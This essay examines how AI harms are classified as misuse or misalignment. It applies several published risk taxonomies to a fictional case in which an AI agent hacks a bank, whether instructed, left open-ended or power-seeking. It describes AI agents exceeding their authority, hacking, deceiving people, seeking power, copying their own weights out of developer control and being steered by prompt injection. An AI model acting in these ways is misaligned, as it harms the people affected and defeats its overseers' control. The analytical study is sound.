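# Misuse or misalignment: whose action is a harmful AI action?

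## Users, developers, AI agents and the two labels

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence most often classify the harm it does as misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that results when a person directs an AI system to a harmful end. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues ends, or uses means, that the people it should answer to did not want. The two are fairly easy to tell apart when a system only produces text or a prediction and a person acts on it. Many systems now work as AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as those for running code or sending messages, to pursue a goal over several steps. When an agent takes a harmful action, a person has usually started it and the agent has usually chosen some of the steps, so it can be hard to say whose action it was.

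One fictional case, in three versions, brings out the difficulty. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote it for an experiment on how people judge cause and blame. Henry Brown has ordinary access to a general-purpose AI system of the kind that millions of people use, and he wants money to launch a political campaign. The system breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. The versions differ in how this comes about:

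- (a) In the instructed version, Brown tells the system to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at that bank. The system finds security flaws, gets past the bank's protections and moves the money out.
- (b) In the open-ended version, Brown says only that the system should make money quickly. The system considers various options and settles on hacking as the most efficient.
- (c) In the power-seeking version, Brown gives no instruction and merely confides his plans and his need for funds. The system infers that money would increase its own influence, which it has come to treat as valuable, and it hacks the bank and moves the money to accounts that it controls.

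Most people would call the instructed version misuse and the power-seeking version misalignment. The open-ended version is harder to classify. Brown wanted money, and the system pursued only that goal, but he never asked for a crime and nothing in the story suggests that he would have agreed to one. Anyone who labels this version has to explain either what Brown did wrong beyond asking vaguely, if it was misuse, or how the system went astray while pursuing only what he had asked for, if it was misalignment.

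### The parties, and what happens between instruction and result

Brown is the user, the person or body that gives the system its task. The developer is the company that trained the model and decided how it should behave. An operator may also set the system up and run it for others. If Brown had reached the system through a budgeting app, the firm behind the app would be the operator. The system is the AI agent itself, not the companies behind it.

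Developers draw up similar lists. In the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the "principals", or parties the model acts for, are Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instructions, although "developers" there means the outside programmers and businesses that Anthropic calls operators. Instructions from these sources can conflict, and OpenAI ranks them in a "chain of command". Instructions can also come from outsiders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, gives the example of a browsing agent that comes across an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker.

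An AI agent makes choices of its own in carrying out an instruction. It breaks the goal into subgoals, picks tools for each, acts, and adjusts to the results. To get from "make money" to an emptied account, Brown's system had to compare ways of making money, choose a target, find a weakness in the bank's defences and arrange somewhere for the money to go. Brown specified none of this. Even in the instructed version, where he named the bank and the method, he left the system to find the flaws and decide how to exploit them. The versions therefore differ in how much the user left open, but even in the instructed version the system made some of the choices.

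Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat this as a matter of degree. They decline to define an agent by a yes-or-no test and list four properties that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
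- goal-directedness, the degree to which it behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, which saves the person from having to specify which papers matter but also takes away their control over that choice. According to OpenAI's account of its Model Spec, this is normal for agentic work, and the model should fill in missing details itself while taking care over side effects in the world.

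Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users check on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so some of them had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 13% of its stops were to clear up a vague or incomplete request. In the open-ended version of the Brown example, an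 agent that did this would have asked Brown whether he wanted to rob a bank.

These figures cover one developer, and largely one kind of work. In a wider sample of tool uses by customers' agents through Anthropic's API, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users agreed to nearly every permission request, which suggests that many clicked without reading. The company has since replaced step-by-step approval with an automated check as the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. These users have authorised the agent's work in general but may have seen none of the steps.

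### Cause, attribution and blame

People arguing about such cases tend to conflate three questions: what caused the harm, whose action it was, and who is to blame. In ordinary life, these questions often have different answers.

If a driver has an epileptic fit at the wheel and the car hits a wall, the fit caused the crash, but crashing the car was not something the driver did in the full sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses a similar case to show that "responsible" can mean only "the cause of", as when people hold a faulty gasket responsible for a breakdown. Philosophers of action separate what a person does from what merely happens to them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) lists sneezing, blushing and thrashing about in a seizure among the events in which a person is usually passive.

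Suppose someone flips a light switch and the house blows up because of a gas leak nobody knew about. Flipping the switch was that person's own action, and it caused the explosion. But they had no reason to expect an explosion, which makes them a poor candidate for blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes of a similar case. Young children also do things and cause things without meeting the general conditions for moral responsibility. An action can also be someone's own under a description they never had in mind. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view these are the same act, although the person meant only to turn on the light.

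Someone other than the person who acted can also be to blame. Suppose a firm hires a delivery driver without checking a driving record full of accidents, and the driver runs someone over. The firm may be at fault, and liable, for negligent hiring, even though the driver was the one who acted. Chan and colleagues use employers' liability to argue that a principal can be responsible for what its agent does, so calling an AI system an agent, or saying that it acted, does not reduce the responsibility of the people behind it.

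Cause does little to distinguish the versions of the bank case. The system's operations and Brown's conversation with it are causes of the theft in every version, since even in the power-seeking one his talk of campaign funds prompted the system to act. Blame does not follow the versions neatly either. In another variation by Carro and Lagnado, the developer's tests show that the system can attack banks, and the developer releases it anyway to beat competitors. That developer could deserve blame whatever Brown said. The versions do differ in who chose the end and who chose the means, and this bears most directly on whose action the theft was. This is the appeal of the attribution view, on which a harm is misuse if the harmful action was the user's and misalignment if it was the system's.

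### Where the labels came from

The two labels developed in separate bodies of work, each with its own idea of whose intentions counted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines "accidents" as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other errors in building a system. In its running example, an office cleaning robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Both count as accidents because the designer did not intend them. The robot has no separate user with wishes of their own, so the account leaves open how to classify an action when the developer and the user want different things.

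*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) took up the cases that the work on accidents had left aside. It considered only scenarios in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises somebody else's AI system, to undermine the security of others, and it sorted these into digital, physical and political threats. It distinguished this subject from AI safety research, which it described as dealing with unintended harm. This was a division of labour between research fields, and Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this report and the paper on accidents. Neither paper offered its label as half of a complete scheme. The 2018 report explicitly left out threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which competitors skimp on safety.

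By 2019 the pair had nonetheless become a usual way to divide up the subject. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. This hides the structural causes further back, which are the incentives and pressures under which people build and deploy AI. With an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. One of their examples was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car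 look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

The objection is good against treating the two labels as a full list of causes, but weaker against using them to say whose action a harm was. A competitive market may explain why a developer released a system that could rob a bank, though the robbery would not be the market's action. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves proposed the structural view as an addition to the other two.

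"Accident" has since become less common as the counterpart of misuse, partly because people understand the word differently. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Another commenter placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Newer classifications often split the old category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, keeps "accident" for unforeseen harm and makes "misalignment" a separate category for systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent.

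### What depends on the label

People choose a remedy partly based on the label. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that the misuse perspective suggests changing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while the accident perspective suggests the need for a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. After the instructed hack, the natural steps are to prosecute Brown, close his account and get the system to refuse such requests. After the power-seeking hack, closing Brown's account would not help, and the developer would have to withdraw or retrain the system.

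OpenAI (2025) builds a similar division into its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. To reduce errors in carrying out a task, the model should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. These measures are of little use against harmful instructions, because the harm comes from doing what the user or developer said, so the model has to refuse or give a limited, safe answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that misuse can occur even when a system follows its instructions perfectly, so preventing it depends on controlling who may use the system, what they are authorized to do with it and how far its help extends.

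A remedy for one problem may worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some approaches need not in principle. They are concerned with future AI of general, human-like ability, but the bank case shows the same tension on a small scale. Training a system to follow its user's wishes more closely would help against the power-seeking hack and probably against the open-ended one. In the version where Brown wants the bank robbed, the same training would make the system carry out the robbery more reliably.

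Some of the response is the same under either label. *Who Owns This Agent?* sorts the harm that agents do by whether the person running the agent meant it, and notes that in both cases somebody must first trace the agent to that person. (Security researchers also call this tracing "attribution", but it establishes who runs an agent, not whose action the harm was.) After that, the label matters a good deal, and choosing the wrong one would do the most harm in the case of the open-ended hack. If the bank and the developer treat it as misuse and ban Brown, the system remains in service and may well hack another bank for the next user who asks it for money.

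## How risk taxonomies define misuse and misalignment

AI risk taxonomies define misuse and misalignment differently. Much of the difference comes from whether a harm is judged against the wishes of the developer, the user or society at large, which can conflict. The taxonomies also differ on whether one event can be both misuse and misalignment. Five of them, published between 2024 and 2026, give conflicting answers about Brown and the bank.

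### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group risks by the kind of defence that works against them, so they ask which party, if any, has bad intent. This gives four areas:

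- Misuse, in which the user deliberately tells the system to do something harmful that the developer does not want it to do. Their fuller definition also covers people who modify or deploy a system for that purpose.
- Misalignment, in which the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- Mistakes, in which a short run of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend and the system did not know would follow.
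- Structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault.

Misuse and misalignment are both defined by the developer's intent. Under these definitions, a system that cheats its own user is misaligned because the developer did not want it to cheat, not because the user objects.

It is unclear what it means for software to do something "knowingly", so Shah and colleagues supply a test. Behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in the process that trained it. The system need not be able to put the factor into words; it is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information off a network's internal activity,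 to detect it.

An extrinsic reason for harm lies in the AI system's surroundings. For example, a system might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, when the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the system did not have. If the user had mentioned the funeral, the system could have foreseen the hurt, and the same joke would be much closer to misalignment.

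The test covers many cases that people would not ordinarily call knowing. One of the paper's examples is a lending program that turns down applicants from minority groups because part of it adjusts scores by protected status. Another is sycophancy. When users said whether they liked an argument before asking for comments on it, one model agreed with them 80% of the time, possibly because the people rating its answers in training had favoured those that matched their own views. A system that fabricates polls to push through a city plan is also misaligned, even if it "believes" that residents would thank it, because its designers would not endorse the deception. The paper's summary diagram gives the driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", which is much narrower than the definition and fits the system that fabricates polls far better than the lending program.

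For a harm to count as a mistake, the user must also not have asked for or intended it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks, an idea the paper takes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, build up slowly enough that people could in principle intervene, as when AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions. Changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented these harms. The paper sets both areas aside on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and that structural problems need new norms and institutions more than technical work by a developer.

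### A system that knowingly obeys

Shah and colleagues point out that misalignment is a property of the system itself, so examining the model is enough to assess it for a given input. Judging misuse requires looking at the wider setting in which people use the system. Misuse therefore depends on a person's purpose and misalignment on the system's reasons, and the purpose and the reasons can both be bad in the same event.

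The instructed hack is both misuse and misalignment. It is misuse because Brown orders the theft and the developer does not want its system to rob banks. The instruction describes a theft, so the system can recognise it as one. By carrying it out, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, which is misalignment. The same holds for any system that carries out a request it can recognise as harmful.

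The longer version of the definition leaves some room to dispute this, because it asks whether the designers would endorse the system's reasons. The system carried out the hack because the user asked it to. A developer that trains a system to do whatever users ask endorses that reason in general, and may have forbidden bank robbery only in its terms of service. In that case the system worked as designed and Brown is at fault. But this argument fails if the developer has tried to teach the system to refuse. Google DeepMind lists such training among its defences against misuse, and a system that complies despite it does so for a reason the developer would not endorse, such as a gap in the training that clever wording exploits. Its compliance is then both a failure of the defences against misuse and a flaw in the system's alignment.

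Users can sometimes get harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. If each step looks innocent, the harm comes from the user's plan, which the system never sees, so the case is misuse alone. Under DeepMind's definitions, then, whether a harmful request counts as only misuse or as both misuse and misalignment depends on what the system could tell about the request, not on how much of the work it did.

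Shah and colleagues write that their scheme "is not a categorization", because the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they expect many real cases to be mixtures. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control. In that case the system takes the initiative, whereas in the instructed hack Brown does. Their advice for mixtures applies to both cases. They recommend using the defences from each area and leave it to future research to find defences made for the combination.

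### Users, communities and society as yardsticks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into three categories. Misuse risks arise when people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, malfunction risks arise when systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society. Misalignment has no category of its own and comes up under malfunctions, in the discussion of how people might lose control of AI systems. The report defines it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". This definition works well when nobody wanted the behaviour. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them, and the report calls it misaligned because no one had intended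 such outputs. The definition works less well for the instructed hack, which only Brown wanted, because it offers no way to choose between his intentions and everybody else's.

The report's account of how misalignment arises is more useful for the open-ended hack. One cause is "goal misspecification", in which a developer or user gives the system a goal that imperfectly captures what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that it was right without making it right more often. "Make money quickly" is also an imperfect goal, since it leaves out limits Brown presumably took for granted. A system can therefore be misaligned while pursuing exactly the goal its user stated.

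The experts say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and two of their cases fit both misuse and malfunction. The first, discussed under malfunctions, is a system that undermines human control because someone designed or instructed it to. That person might be malicious, might think that less human control would be a good thing, or might have become attached to the system and want to free it from its restrictions. "Malfunction" is an odd heading for this, since the system would be doing what the person told it to do. The second, discussed under misuse, is an attack on an AI system during its development. The attacker could give the system a hidden objective that guides its behaviour after release. Researchers have trained systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established how feasible such tampering is in practice. The system would then pursue an objective that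 its developer never wanted, because the attacker had put it there.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from a Washington think tank, has an even looser definition. It counts a system as misaligned when its behaviour departs from what "its developers or users intended". The "or" can be read two ways. If departing from either party's intentions is enough, the instructed hack is misalignment, and so is every refusal that a user did not want. If the behaviour has to depart from both, the instructed hack does not count. The guide also counts ordinary misunderstandings as misalignment, such as advice to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. These would usually be mistakes in DeepMind's scheme.

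OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) applies the word "misaligned" to users and websites as well as to models. Operator was an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, and OpenAI planned its safeguards around three kinds of "misaligned actors": a user who asks for a harmful task, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a website that tries to manipulate the agent. OpenAI judged the user's tasks against its usage policies and the model's actions against the user's intent.

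Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Under OpenAI's wording, these errors count as misalignment, although there is no sign that the model had any aim other than the user's. Shah and colleagues, at another company, would call most errors of this kind mistakes.

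The card's third risk is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction where the agent will read it. In its list of actors, OpenAI attributes this risk to the website, but the same card introduces prompt injection as the "final category for model mistakes". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the attacker has to plant the instruction and the model has to follow it. In OpenAI's test on 31 such scenarios, the model was susceptible in 62% with no safeguards and in 23% with mitigations. The attacks were the same in both tests, so the improvement came entirely from changes to the system.

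When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model that May, it listed the same three risks but dropped the phrase about misaligned actors. It still described mistakes as actions "misaligned with the user's intent". OpenAI soon built Operator's browsing into a broader product, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) extends the earlier controls.

### Alignment among four parties

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google DeepMind, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* in 2024, a year before the company published its four areas of risk. They describe alignment as a relationship among the AI assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these parties at the expense of another. For example, it might manipulate the user to serve its own goals or the developer's, or restrict the user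 too much in pursuit of a collective goal such as national security. A system is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

One entry on their list changes how the instructed hack is classified. It counts a system as misaligned if it favours its user at society's expense, even if it does precisely what the user wants. Assistants, they write, should be "loyal but not too loyal". A system that is only intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, could therefore fail their standard. Brown's obedient system does fail it, whatever the developer intended or the system knew.

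The developer's wishes count for much less here than in DeepMind's later scheme. Gabriel and colleagues consider a system that favours the user at the developer's expense, for instance through strong privacy protections that deny the developer valuable data. They say this might be bad for business but would not necessarily count against the system ethically. The weak point of their account is the word "disproportionately", because applying it requires principles for how much each party may claim. They hope to get these from a fair process of public deliberation, which is a demanding requirement for anyone who has to classify an incident quickly. The bank robbery is an easy case because no plausible principle would let Brown's campaign outweigh the savings of the bank's customers. A system that helps its user win a job over an equally qualified rival would be harder to judge.

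### Coding who did it

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from other people's lists. The March 2026 version of their database, which is based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The team codes each risk by its cause on three questions:

- Entity: did a decision or action by humans cause the risk, or one by an AI system? "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of the two, and also risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified.
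- Intent: was the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional), or an unexpected one (unintentional)? "Other" is for risks whose description does not make this clear.
- Timing: did the risk occur before or after deployment? "Other" means both, or no stated time.

Coders must choose exactly one answer to each. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to the attribution view, because it directly classifies harm by whose decision or action led to it.

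The team assigned 42% of the risks it could code to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "Other" (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). These figures reflect how researchers have described risks, not how often people or systems cause harm. Slattery and colleagues concede that the split between humans and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the interaction of the two, and they found that existing frameworks seldom theorise that interaction. They have also not tested whether independent coders would classify the risks the same way.

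A separate classification in the database sorts risks by type of harm. One domain covers malicious actors and misuse, and another covers failures of AI systems, including systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. A risk may fall into more than one domain, so the database can classify it as both misuse and misalignment, but it allows only one entry for who caused the risk.

### The bank case in each scheme

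None of these schemes comes with a ruling on Brown. The table applies the wording of each to the three versions of the case.

| Scheme | (a) Instructed hack | (b) Open-ended hack | (c) Power-seeking hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse and misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse; also misalignment if the developer or society is the yardstick | Malfunction, through a misspecified goal | Malfunction, through misalignment |
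| OpenAI | Misaligned user | Misaligned model, if Brown did not want a crime | Misaligned model |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Misaligned system: favours the user over society | Misaligned system: favours the user over society | Misaligned system: favours itself over society |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal coding | Human, intentional; or "Other" | AI, intentional; or "Other" | AI, intentional |

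The open-ended hack is hard to classify by intuition, but it is misalignment under DeepMind's scheme. Brown did not instruct the system to cause harm, so there was no misuse. The system chose hacking after considering the alternatives, and the developer would not have wanted it to, so it was misaligned regardless of what Brown would have thought of the plan. Under OpenAI's scheme, the classification depends on Brown's view, because a model mistake is an action misaligned with the user's intent. If the theft would have horrified him, the hack was a model mistake. If he would have accepted it, the model did nothing against his intent, and he never asked for a harmful task, so the hack was neither misuse nor a model mistake.

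Gabriel and colleagues describe the instructed and open-ended hacks the same way, because both favour Brown at society's expense. They discuss malicious use by users in a separate chapter, so they can condemn Brown as well, but their list of misalignments is based on who gains and who loses, not who chose the crime. The open-ended and power-seeking hacks look alike in the MIT coding, because in each case the theft was an expected result of a goal the system was pursuing. The coding has no field for whose goal it was, which is the main difference between those two hacks.

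Shah and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expressly allow a case to fall into two categories, as the MIT repository does when it sorts risks by type of harm. But neither DeepMind's scheme nor the international report has a name for a harm that needed both a person and a system, so the closest they come is applying two labels. OpenAI's card does not forbid a second label, and in effect it gives prompt injection two, but it has no heading for cases where the user and the model are both at fault. If Operator had carried out a harmful task, the card would put the risk under the user and the failed refusal under the safeguards.

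The MIT coding allows a single answer, but it is the only one of the five with an explicit place for a joint cause. A coder who thought that Brown's instruction and the system's choices together caused the theft would pick "Other". That code also covers risks whose descriptions never say who caused them, so a reader of the database cannot tell whether "Other" means two known contributors or no known cause without checking the original description.

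### When the developer is the user

Suppose that the company that trained the system, rather than Brown, orders it to rob the bank. The harm is then neither misuse nor misalignment under DeepMind's definitions, because both require harm against the developer's intent. It is not a mistake, because the system could tell what it was doing, and it is not a structural risk, because someone intended it. An obvious crime therefore falls outside all four areas. Shah and colleagues say that the areas are not exhaustive, and a company planning its own safety work will naturally think first about outsiders and faulty systems. Still, the definitions are a poor fit for a government or a criminal group that builds its own system.

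The other schemes classify the company's robbery more easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misuse as the deliberate use of AI to cause harm and does not mention the developer, so the robbery qualifies. Gabriel and colleagues count it as a form of misalignment when an AI benefits its developer at society's expense. The MIT coding would record the cause as human and intentional, as it would when Brown gives the order. OpenAI's scheme would class the company as a misaligned user, but only as judged by usage policies that the company itself writes and can change.

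"The developer's intent" is also ambiguous, because a developer is an organisation whose members may want different things. If one employee secretly gives a system a hidden objective, the employee's intent differs from the company's, and DeepMind's definitions again give a clear answer. The employee misuses the system by modifying it, and the system is misaligned. If the chief executive orders the same change, it is unclear whether the company's intent is expressed by the order or by the published policy that the order breaks.

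A similar doubt arises with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Someone who retrains one to rob banks has done part of a developer's work. If that person counts as the developer, the robbery matches the developer's intent and is not misuse. Shah and colleagues include modifying a system among the ways of misusing it, which suggests that they still define misuse by the original developer's intent.

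## Attribution as the test: whose action was it?

The attribution view chooses between misuse and misalignment by asking who acted. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk drawing on research at OpenAI, puts the contrast as people using AIs to do bad things and AIs deciding by themselves to do them. Set out as an argument, the view runs as follows:

1. A harm is misuse only if the harmful action was the user's.
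2. A harm is misalignment only if the harmful action was the system's.
3. Each harmful action belongs to one party.
4. So settling whose action it was settles the label.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because they state only what each label requires. If the harmful action was the user's, the harm was not misalignment, but it may not have been misuse either. A user who mistypes an account number, so that the agent pays a stranger, has caused the loss, but few people would call that misuse. Similarly, if an agent emails the wrong person, the action is the agent's, but many would call it a mistake rather than misalignment. A defender can repair the argument by limiting it to harms that are either misuse or misalignment. The argument is then valid, and its conclusion is true if the premises are.

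### Definitions that do not ask who acted

Several definitions in use leave out who acted. Under Google DeepMind's definition, Brown commits misuse in the instructed version by giving the order, whether the break-in that follows is his action or the system's.

Giving the order was itself an action of Brown's, as a defender will reply, but the case then contains two actions, the order and the break-in, and the defender needs to specify which is the harmful one. If it is the order, the premise about misuse is true but uninformative, since every order is the action of the person who gives it. If it is the break-in, the premise conflicts with DeepMind's definition, under which Brown misuses the system even if the break-in was entirely the system's action.

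The premise about misalignment has a similar problem. The international expert report on AI safety defines misalignment as a propensity, and a system can have a propensity to rob banks without having robbed one. Even if the instructed hack was wholly Brown's action, it would be evidence that the system is willing to rob banks on request, which its developer would want to know and correct. Other definitions compare what happened with what somebody wanted, or depend on who gained at whose expense. Applying them to the bank case requires knowing something about what Brown and the developer wanted, but it doesn't require a theory of action.

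This makes the attribution view a proposal about how to use the words. It does not refute the view, because people may define the labels differently if they have a good reason. But the proposal is useful only if there is a workable way to tell whose action a harm was.

### Whether an AI system can act at all

Some writers reject the premise about misalignment for a more basic reason. They do not think AI systems act. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had got into outside databases, including government ones, when they could not complete their tasks otherwise. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objected to calling such agents "rogue", which implies that an agent independently decided to do something forbidden. Higgins saw no sign that OpenAI had forbidden hacking, holds that AI cannot take independent actions, and thinks such talk lets companies avoid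 responsibility. However, whether anyone had forbidden the hacking bears on whether the agents disobeyed, but it does not settle whether they acted, since people also choose to do things nobody has forbidden.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a similar position on more theoretical grounds. It describes agentic AI as human agency that people delegate to computers, so responsibility stays with the people.

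*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) gives a fuller argument through a thought experiment. A fully automated factory builds cars, but only after a person presses a start button. One day the robots find that a part is missing, so they adapt other parts to replace it and produce a working car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because they executed a program that allowed for adaptation from the beginning and would have done nothing without the button. The open-ended hack looks much like this case, with Brown's request as the button and the hack as the improvised part.

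Calderonio answers several objections:

- People also respond to outside triggers, such as an alarm clock. But a person can ignore the alarm and stay in bed, and living things act even without a trigger, whereas an algorithm does nothing until something activates it.
- Chan and colleagues hold that people delegate tasks to AI agents, which then act on their behalf. Calderonio replies that delegation normally involves some acceptance by the one who receives the task. A program cannot decline, so pressing the button only activates it.
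- A system might refuse some requests. In that case, Calderonio says, it is applying criteria that its programmer chose, and the will that opposes the user is the programmer's.
- Large models show abilities that nobody programmed into them. Calderonio accepts this but points out that they still need activation and input, unlike children, who eventually leave their parents' control.

These answers establish that something outside the system has to start the process, but not who chose the method, which is the hard question about the open-ended hack. Brown's request started the process but did not favour hacking over trading shares or selling a car. Calderonio comes close to admitting this about the factory, conceding that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible for an outcome they could neither foresee nor control.

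The fact that a person started an agent also explains less of what it does the longer it runs. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes persistent agents that work under a standing delegation, a general purpose that the user sets once. Such an agent can select its next task as conditions change, with no current request from anyone. Someone still started the agent, but they may have done so months before the action in question, with nothing like it in mind.

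If the sceptics are right, the attribution view has the odd consequence that no harm is ever misalignment, because no harmful action is ever the system's. Even the power-seeking hack has to be either Brown's action or nobody's. A sceptic would do better to drop the attribution view and use "misalignment" to mean a defect in a product, like a fault in a car's brakes. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for the law of civil wrongs, takes this approach to a case in which an agent drifts into producing self-harm content that its user never sought. The conversation log contains no chain of subgoals connecting the user's objective to this content, so the proposal treats the harm as the result of a design defect, namely the lack of a mechanism for checking the system's course against the user's goals.

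Treating the system as defective, like a car with faulty brakes, rather than as something that acts would change little in practice, because the developer would still have to withdraw or retrain it. Unlike faulty brakes, though, the system can compare several ways of failing and pick the most efficient. Engineers looking for this kind of defect therefore have to study how the system selects its means, much as they would if they thought it acted.

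Defenders of AI agency mostly avoid claiming that AI systems have minds like ours. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes three philosophical views of what agency requires. On the first, an agent acts from mental states such as beliefs and desires, as when someone who wants coffee reaches for the cup. The second allows action without prior intention, such as jumping up to dance when music starts. The third reserves the fuller kind of agency for beings that can reflect on their own desires and make policies for themselves. The paper's own account requires no human-like mental states. For example, a robot can navigate a room and carry out complex tasks there without human-like beliefs about the room. The paper defines autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and grades it by level, with the lowest level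 for systems that can do only what their principal dictates.

A sceptic could fairly say that this partly just changes the meaning of "act", but the thinner meaning may be enough for the attribution view, which depends on where the choice to hack was made and not on whether the system had a guilty mind. Companies would still bear responsibility, as Chan and colleagues argued. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same worry as Higgins, that the people who design and operate agents might point to the agents' autonomy to absolve themselves. It proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources for repairing it afterwards. A developer could then owe the bank money for something the system did.

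### One event under several descriptions

Even if AI systems can act, asking whose action a harmful action is also assumes that each one belongs to one party. The philosophy of action offers some help with this assumption, starting with what makes an event someone's action. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, answers that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description. Suppose a man deliberately empties a cup that he thinks contains tea, but it contains coffee. Spilling the coffee was his action, although he did not do it intentionally. If somebody had jogged his hand, the spill would not have been his action.

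So the fact that Brown never meant to rob a bank does not by itself show that the open-ended hack was not his action. Davidson imagines an officer who presses a button to have a steward bring him tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Davidson concludes that the officer sank the ship, on the principle that "an agent causes what his actions cause".

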